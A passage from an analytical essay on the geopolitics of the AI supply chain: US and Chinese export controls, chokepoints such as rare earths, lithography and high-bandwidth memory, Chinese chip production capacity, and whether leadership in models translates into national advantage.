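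Chip factories are likely to change more slowly, because much of what their engineers know has never been written down. An AI system could learn some of it from the measurements that machines record on every wafer. TSMC, the leader, has more of these records for advanced chips than anyone else, so it would benefit first. This would also create a new risk, because copying a model that had learned to diagnose TSMC's production problems would be far easier than hiring a thousand engineers.

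## Can a country use its part of the chain against the others?

The United States, China and several smaller countries each control something that the others need to build AI. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can turn such a position into power. Businesses looking for efficiency route their trade through a few hubs, which then become hard to avoid. A government with authority over a hub can collect information from it (what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

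One of their main examples is SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium that about 11,000 financial institutions used in 2016. The United States and its European allies could gather information from SWIFT and cut a country off from it, as happened to Iran in 2012. A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. For instance, the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic, but it had no institutions for disconnecting other countries. Where several countries host the hubs, as in chipmaking, their governments have to cooperate.

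### What makes a chokepoint work

The power a country gets from a chokepoint depends partly on its market share, but also on how quickly buyers can find a substitute and how much stock they hold. A country with 90% of the supply has little power over buyers who can find a substitute within a month. A factory that holds two months of a material and needs a year to approve a new supplier could be idle for ten months, but with a year's stock it might never stop.

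A cut-off also hurts the country that imposes it. Its companies lose sales, and worried customers may look for other suppliers even after trade resumes. The target may also control something the first country needs.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for every shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. It cited national security, but the two governments were also arguing over a South Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War.

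Japan appeared to be in a strong position. AnandTech's *Supply of DRAM, NAND & Displays Could Be Disrupted* reported that Japanese companies made 70 to 90% of the world's supply. A licence review could take three months, and South Korean companies usually held only one or two months of stock, so Japan could have stopped some factories just by processing licences slowly.

Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compares South Korea's imports from Japan with their average over the previous 18 months:

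| Chemical | Japan's earlier share of South Korean imports | Imports from Japan in July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | Up 92% | Up 10% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | Up 9% | Down 17% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | Down 82% | Down 88% |

Kim concludes that companies stockpiled the chemical for which they depended most on Japan and switched suppliers where they had alternatives. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the photoresist in the table never needed the new licences. Makioka and Zhang (2024) point out in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* that the controls applied only to photoresist for EUV lithography and a few other types, which were less than 1% of the trade category by quantity.

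Hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers, was the real test. Japan never formally banned exports of the liquid form but effectively blocked them for more than four months, according to Haggard and Kim. They found no significant change in the profitability of South Korean chip companies. Imports of chipmaking equipment fell sharply for a short time, so some companies may have postponed expansion, but weak demand for memory chips that year could also explain the fall.

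Samsung bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian supplier owned by JSR, one of the Japanese companies that the controls were supposed to restrain. Companies that own a chokepoint usually want to keep selling, even when governments impose controls.

South Korea retaliated by removing Japan from its list of trusted trading partners. It also more than doubled its annual budget for materials and components, to 2.1 trillion won. A local company, Soulbrain, learned to make extremely pure hydrogen fluoride. *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* (Jeong, 2022) calls this drive for self-sufficiency stagnant because imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride rose by 34% in 2021. But those imports had fallen by 86% between 2018 and 2020, so the rise brought them back to only about 19% of their 2018 level. Imports of Japanese photoresist, which was harder to replace, kept growing.

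Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after South Korea's government offered to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. The offer was close to what Japan wanted, but it came almost four years after the controls began and under a different president, so the controls probably had little to do with it.

### The first American and Chinese controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Many of the factories involved are abroad, but Washington claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law can cover a foreign-made product if its maker used American technology. The United States had first tried the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, which affected Huawei's suppliers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix (Triolo, 2024). Because every advanced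 chip factory uses American tools, the rule reaches hubs outside the United States.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing chips for China with slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the United States replaced the connection speed criterion with one based on how much computing a chip does for its size. It also required licences for shipments to more than 40 countries, to stop traders from routing chips through them to China (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023)).

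In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, the United States added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to its export controls on China, and the next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban made these materials more expensive but didn't stop chip production.

### How 2025 ended in a truce

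China applied stronger pressure in April 2025, when it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers had small stocks and no quick replacement, so some stopped production within weeks.

In late May the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design software to China without a licence. It withdrew the order in early July, after China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. Chinese designers could work for a while with the software they already had, so China was under less immediate pressure than the carmakers. But the designers would eventually have needed updates to design chips for new manufacturing processes.

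The next dispute began on 29 September, when the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). This included Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Wingtech. A day later the Dutch government gave itself power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared the loss of European technology. China then blocked exports from the company's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of its chips.

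Honda and other carmakers had to cut production because they lacked parts that often cost only a few cents. China began to allow exports of the chips again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's chips were not advanced, but carmakers had approved those particular parts and couldn't quickly approve others.

On 9 October, China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or if its makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A €240 million EUV machine would have needed a licence if it contained €240,000 of Chinese rare earths. China could have demanded a say in sales between two other countries, although it would have struggled to trace such small amounts through several layers of suppliers.

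President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on selling critical software to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Three weeks after the announcement, he and President Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period. China kept its licence requirement for the seven rare earths, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

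When the year ran out, the two governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026)). China also extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser stresses that licensing continues and that sales to the American military remain forbidden. The truce hasn't restored normal trade. In the first half of 2026, China's rare earth exports to the United States were about 20% below their average for 2022 to 2024, according to customs data.

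### Rented and smuggled chips

American chip controls have leaked badly. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their AI compute abroad and get another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain because the trade is illegal.

Renting grew out of an ambiguity in American rules. From October 2023, they forbade sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but they didn't clearly forbid a data centre in one of those countries from selling computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The analyst Dylan Patel said in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, many of them for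 ByteDance and other Chinese companies (ChinaTalk, *EMERGENCY EDITION*).

The Biden administration tried to limit this in its last days by dividing the world into three groups and capping how many chips the middle group could buy (Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025)). The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and on 19 November 2026 replaced it with one aimed directly at renting. A data centre anywhere in the world that uses chips covered by American controls now needs an American licence to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power.

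The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would need about five months to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek's R1, and more than four years for OpenAI's o1. The rule therefore allows small experiments but not the training of a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

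The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that export law didn't cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for authority to regulate this, as noted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies may also get around the rule by using middlemen in other countries.

The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth roughly 3.25 months. At that rate, Chinese companies would fall about 1.3 months further behind if they lost the rented quarter of their compute and couldn't replace it. Losing the smuggled fifth as well would raise this to 2.8 months, but smuggled chips already in China will keep working. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would be hurt more than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are thought to have large stocks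 of Nvidia chips to fall back on.

To make smuggling harder, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track where its processors are. One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check could detect a chip moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but it couldn't identify the customer using it, so the new rule expects data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers. Together, these measures would give Washington a chip-industry version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

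### Why China refused Nvidia's chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to China. Although China needed more computing power, it has effectively blocked imports of the H200 so that its companies will buy Chinese chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there.

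Refusing the H200 hurt China less than it seemed to, because Chinese developers could rent better chips abroad. The new limits on renting make refusal more harmful. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, so Beijing could relieve a shortage by letting some into mainland China.

China has also proposed controls on its own AI. In October 2026 it published a draft covering 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies that deploy certain models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website, and it exempts technology that is already public. These controls would probably make a weak chokepoint, because foreign customers can buy better American models and China can't take back the open-weight models they have already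 downloaded. The draft could be more effective at stopping Chinese companies from following Manus in moving their technology abroad.

### Do controls preserve the American lead?

Export controls slow a rival's AI development now, but they also give it a reason to replace what it can't buy. Suppose China could buy 100 units of compute a year for as long as it liked. Under controls it gets only 50 a year for eight years, but by then it has learned to make 100 itself. If AI gives someone a decisive advantage within those eight years, the controls were worth it for the United States. If the contest lasts longer, the United States may have done better to keep China as a dependent customer. So people who disagree about controls often disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

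There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. They repeatedly name compute as a main constraint, and Goujon and colleagues conclude that the controls keep China's total compute well below America's. After the rule on renting, Tencent's president said that the company would train its models more slowly.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has grown from under 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The controls can't explain all of this growth, since China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022. China's refusal of the H200 also weakens the argument that selling it American chips would keep it dependent, because Beijing preferred to protect its own industry even when it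 could buy them.

The current debate is over the MATCH Act, a bill that would stop China from buying most of the older, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that existing rules still allow. Its supporters point out that Chinese chipmakers have bought many of them. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make AI chips for Huawei, though only about 40% of the chips work, half the usual yield.

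Opponents reply that ASML and other toolmakers use their Chinese revenue to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, so the ban would make those chips scarcer everywhere. An early version of the ban would have stopped ASML from servicing machines it had already sold. Critics warned that a Chinese company might then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

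Congress has since softened that provision, and toolmakers would now need American permission to service restricted machines. By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and would also restrict renting them. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. None of the three is law yet. They had stalled for much of the year until a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, increased support for them (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

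Controls on chip sales and rentals probably slow Chinese AI by months rather than years. The case for restricting older chipmaking tools is weaker, because the harm to other industries and to the toolmakers is larger, and China is already replacing some of the equipment.

### How mutual dependence restrains both countries

Each country could do the other far more damage than it has so far. The United States could try to stop all sales of advanced chips, design software and tool parts, and China could stop exporting rare earths and magnets. They have held back partly because each expects the other to retaliate. In 2025 the ban on design software lasted about five weeks, and China's October rules led to a truce within three weeks. When the United States restricted renting in November 2026, China left its minerals ban suspended and extended the suspension eight days later.

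China can cause a crisis faster by withholding magnets than the United States can by withholding chips, which helps China in a negotiation. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, whereas a shortage of chips slows an AI laboratory gradually. But the United States can do lasting harm, because a Chinese company can't easily make up for a year of missed research.

Both sides still keep adding smaller measures despite this restraint, and it may not last. Both governments are paying to reduce their dependence, and whichever succeeds first will risk less by using its own chokepoints. Goujon and colleagues expect Beijing to use its control over critical inputs if Washington tightens controls further, so the MATCH Act will test whether the restraint holds.

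### What leverage do the smaller countries have?

The Netherlands controls the clearest chokepoint, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell them to China since 2019, and it extended the restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023. It opposes the MATCH Act, a US bill that could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill would give allies about eight months to adopt similar rules, then impose the rules on those that hadn't. ASML would find it hard to defy them because its EUV light source comes from San Diego. But the United States needs ASML to expand its own chip production, so punishing the company severely would also hurt the United States.

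Japan supplies photoresist, wafers and coating machines. Its 2019 dispute with South Korea showed that it is willing to use its position as a supplier, and that customers respond by looking elsewhere. Restricting exports of EUV photoresist would be more effective than restricting hydrogen fluoride, which is easier to replace. South Korea could slow the production of American AI chips by withholding high-bandwidth memory, but Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring new equipment into their large factories in China. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence.

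Taiwan has the greatest economic leverage because it makes nearly all the best AI processors, but it can hardly threaten the United States, whose help it would need in a war with China. It did restrict chip exports to South Africa in September 2025, because South Africa wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, but it suspended the measure within days when South Africa offered talks.

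These governments have the most influence when Washington needs their cooperation to make a control work. If the Netherlands and Japan both refused to restrict older lithography machines, the United States would have few of its own to withhold, because the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make almost all of them. It would have to coerce two allies that supply tools and materials its own chip factories need.

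## Could the United States or China build the whole chain alone?

A country that made every part of the AI value chain at home would not be vulnerable to other countries' chokepoints. Chips are the hardest part for both the United States and China, because making them requires machines and experience that money alone can't buy.

### What self-sufficiency would cost

The best-known estimate is in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by the consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's trade association. The study estimates that for every major region to make all the chips it used in 2019, with its own designers, software, machines, materials and factories, would have cost $900 billion to $1.2 trillion upfront, plus $45 to $125 billion a year, and raised chip prices by 35 to 65%. The American share of the upfront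 cost would have been $350 to $420 billion, and China's $175 to $250 billion.

Later publications mostly repeat these numbers. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) says global trade has cut chip prices by 25 to 40%, which is the same estimate expressed as a saving. If a $100 chip would cost $135 to $165 without trade, trade makes it 26 to 39% cheaper.

The estimate is out of date, since worldwide chip sales grew from $412 billion in 2019 to $795.6 billion in 2025. If the upfront cost grew in proportion, it would be around $1.7 to $2.4 trillion today. That figure is rough, because some of the growth in sales came from higher prices. The industry also wanted subsidies for American factories and open trade for everything else, so it had a reason to make full self-sufficiency look hopeless.

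The cost is less daunting than it was in 2021. The American share of the original estimate is about half of what five American technology companies were expected to invest in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. But the estimate assumes that every new company succeeds. It includes $90 to $275 billion for developing chipmaking machines worldwide, but nothing for failed attempts such as Nikon's and Canon's at EUV.

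Varas and colleagues calculated that the United States could make the advanced processors for its defence, telephone networks and other critical infrastructure in two or three new factories, for around $60 billion over ten years. Making all its chips at home would cost more than $1 trillion over the same period. The smaller plan protects the country against losing Taiwan's factories, but not against losing its other suppliers.

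### How many AI chips can SMIC make?

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes most of the new processor dies on a 7-nanometre process. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times with older lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade, even with more exposures.

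A single defect can ruin a whole die, so large dies are more likely to fail. In a simple model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of them also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get more than three times as many working pairs from each wafer.

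Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make enough dies for 1.2 million to just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. The high figure assumes that half of the dies work and that half of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to Ascend. The low figure assumes a quarter of the capacity and a pessimistic yield. The smaller allocation accounts for a factor of two between the estimates, so the remaining factor of 2.5 has to come from the yield, which implies that about 20% of the dies work in the low case. The same arithmetic gives the numbers in between, in millions of chips:

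| Share of 7 nm capacity used for Ascend | 20% yield | 40% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The middle column matches the yield of about 40% reported for SMIC's AI chips. Most of the capacity not used for Ascend makes processors for Huawei's phones, so Ascend's share is partly a political choice. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that phone processors were better business for SMIC because they are smaller. Even 6 million Ascend chips would only equal the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to September 2025, and each Blackwell is several times as powerful.

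### Memory may run out first

SMIC's dies also need memory, and the United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has begun making HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only 25 to 30% of its eight-layer stacks work at first, and about 70% of those pass the final tests, according to iXBT's *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which cites the South Korean newspaper Chosun. That leaves 18 to 21 usable stacks out of every 100.

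CXMT can make the individual memory chips well enough, but small failure rates compound when it stacks them. If each of eight layers succeeds 85% of the time, only 27% of stacks work. Raising the success rate per layer to 96% makes 72% of stacks work. SK Hynix gets yields of around 70% on the next generation, HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that CXMT will start making HBM3E too, although only 20 to 30% of its output is usable.

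Epoch AI expects Huawei to build a version of the Ascend 950 with Chinese HBM, using four stacks per chip. Six million of these chips would need 24 million good stacks, and at a 20% yield CXMT would have to make 120 million stacks to get that many. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese manufacturers can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, or just under a million good stacks.

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million chips in 2026, which is possible only because it has other sources of memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. Smugglers bring in more. Huawei has also designed a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory and makes up half of the year's expected output. This version works well for the first stage of answering a question, when the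 model processes the whole prompt at once. It is less suited to writing the answer, when the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory over and over.

CXMT can afford to keep trying. It made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. AI demand helped because CXMT's foreign rivals moved capacity to HBM, which made ordinary memory scarce and expensive. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

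### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. In computing power, Nvidia's output would equal 23 million H100 chips and Huawei's 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's. Under assumptions favourable to Huawei, that figure rises to only 6%.

If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would make about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Nvidia should have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. The gap in computing power would shrink less than the gap in memory because Nvidia is improving its processors faster. Nvidia should get 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028.

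A forecast by the investment bank UBS, reported in Hindustan Times, seems much more favourable to China. UBS estimates that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The two forecasts are compatible, because UBS measures the share of China's chips that come from domestic suppliers, while Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Suppose China buys 40 chips at home and 60 abroad. If domestic supply rises to 45 and imports fall to five, the domestic share reaches 90%, but China has only half as many chips as before. For now, Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, gave this as the reason for not expanding fully into foreign markets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

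*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. The estimated total is equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs and work out how much power the buildings could use. They then inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales.

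Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. The share is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has reached the 1.5 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

Horinger is also weak evidence of what China can make alone. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, in breach of American controls.

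Chinese chips are more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the HBM version of Huawei's Ascend 950 in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it doesn't intend to train models on them. It tried to train a model on earlier Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, although the shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to help improve it.

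### China's toolmakers and the EUV prototype

SMIC and CXMT need more chipmaking machines to expand. Most still come from foreign companies, but those companies are losing market share to Chinese suppliers. Goujon and colleagues calculate that the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China have shrunk by 3% a year since mid-2024, while those of the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by 36% a year. If the whole market followed these trends, Chinese suppliers' share would rise from a quarter to more than half in a little over three years. The largest Chinese supplier, Naura, makes nearly every type of machine except those for lithography. By the end of 2025, it was selling more in China than Tokyo Electron or KLA.

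Lithography is China's biggest gap. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive after 2030.

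The history of EUV suggests that producing the light is an early step. Researchers first demonstrated the technique in 1986, and factories began using it in 2018, after ASML had spent $8 billion to bring it into production. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. China should need less time than ASML did, because it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. But it still has to match Zeiss's mirrors and the reliability of ASML's machines.

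In the meantime, Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to fit as many transistors into each square millimetre of chip area by 2031 as a 1.4-nanometre process would. Stacking is much harder with large AI chips than with small phone chips. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the two-layer stacks would work for a small phone die, but only about 1% would for an 800-square-millimetre AI die, before counting any faults in joining the layers. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030.

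LogicFolding also leaves China dependent on foreign suppliers. The machines that join the layers come mainly from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. American controls don't cover these machines yet, and China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of that year. The Chinese company Naura introduced its own version in March 2026.

### What the new American factories make

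In 2019 the United States had no factories making chips below 10 nanometres. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for these chips and South Korea had the rest. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in grants and a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. It produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. By then, TSMC's factories in Taiwan were already making 3-nanometre chips in volume and preparing to make 2-nanometre ones. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. But the first Blackwell dies made there had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant near the Arizona factory and expects to open it in 2028.

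Intel makes processors in Arizona on 18A, the most advanced process that any company has both developed and put into production in the United States. Intel is also the main customer for 18A. Samsung makes older chips in Austin, Texas, and has a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla at a new factory in nearby Taylor.

The United States is further behind in memory. Micron makes conventional DRAM in Virginia and expects its new factory in Idaho to start production in 2027, but the memory chips in its HBM come from Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix plans to assemble HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory chips made in South Korea.

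Making chips in the United States costs more, though perhaps not as much more as people feared. Varas and colleagues estimated that building a factory there and running it for ten years cost 25 to 50% more than in Asia, and that subsidies explained 40 to 70% of the difference. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost 5 to 20% more. AI companies can easily afford that, since the processor dies are a small part of an accelerator's cost.

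These factories reduce the danger from a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, but they still need Dutch machines and Japanese materials. TSMC's factories also depend on the company's research in Taiwan.

### One country against a coalition

Goujon and colleagues argue that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all of AI's supply chains, in which they include everything from minerals to phones and robots. China has companies working on almost every step and a $47.5 billion state investment fund for chips. It also has enough customers to keep those companies in business, since it already bought about a quarter of the world's chips in 2019. Goujon and colleagues think the United States is strong only together with its partners. It has large gaps in minerals, lithography, memory and electronics manufacturing, and its allies fill most of them.

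China has more reason than the United States to try to build the whole chain alone, but it may not be more likely to succeed. American companies haven't tried to replace ASML or Japan's resist makers because they can buy from them, whereas export controls leave Chinese companies little choice but to try. If its allies refused to sell, the United States would have a lot to build on, including ASML's light-source business in San Diego and Micron's knowledge of HBM. China's most advanced chips still depend on foreign machines, and nobody has shown that it can replace them all.

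If all trade in chips and chipmaking supplies stopped tomorrow, China might for a while make more finished AI accelerators than the United States, which makes hardly any of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need. Both countries' factories would soon run short of spare parts. But the United States would start with far more computing power, and it and its allies would have a strong reason to restore trade with each other.

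The United States and its partners are together far ahead of China. TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nanometres as SMIC and Huawei have at 7. The coalition also has more companies competing to improve each part, and a larger market to pay for their research.

Huawei's lag behind Nvidia is the main reason to doubt that a closed system could catch up. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's best chip does about seven times as many calculations a second as Huawei's, and the gap should grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, when Rubin's successor arrives. Even if Huawei kept to its plans, it would remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. McGuire also concludes that Huawei is falling further behind rather than becoming a serious competitor.

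Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That is less than Nvidia's expected output in 2026, so Huawei would be more than four years behind in total computing power produced. Huawei could do better if LogicFolding works sooner than planned or if China gets EUV machines before 2030, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by then.

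A four-year lag in chip production could mean a shorter lag in AI models. If China had only 1% of America's compute, it would be between six and seven doublings behind, or about 22 months at the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling. That rate comes from much smaller gaps and may not hold at a hundredfold disadvantage. The estimate also leaves out whatever Chinese laboratories could still learn from American models, which would shorten the lag.

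## Does the country with the best models gain the most from AI?

An AI model adds to a country's wealth or power only when people use it. The country that builds the best models may not use AI most widely, and foreign customers may settle for cheaper models.

### Ding's theory of great powers

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that using technology has mattered more than inventing it. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Ding thinks a country gains more by spreading such a technology through its whole economy than by dominating the "leading sectors" of its day, the new and fast-growing industries usually used to explain the rise of great powers.

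If a new industry makes up 2% of an economy and doubles its own productivity, total output rises by about 2%. If a general-purpose technology raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 80% of the economy, output rises by 8%. A few brilliant inventors may be enough to create the new industry, but the broader gain takes large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a bank, a hospital or a railway. Ding therefore puts most weight on educating and training these engineers.

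One of his cases is Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but that was not enough to keep Japan gaining on the United States, and its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s. American companies used computers in more parts of the economy, helped by universities that had made computer science a standard degree, while computers did much less for Japan's service industries. The benefits of computers were slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the 1990s.

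*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate with Ding about his book. In it, David Kang offers a simpler explanation for why Japan didn't overtake the United States. He says Japan had only a third as many people, so it would have needed three times the income per person to match the American economy. Kang overstates the gap, since Japan had almost half as many people, but it would still have needed about twice the income per person. Population therefore explains why Japan didn't become the largest economy, but not why its productivity stopped catching up.

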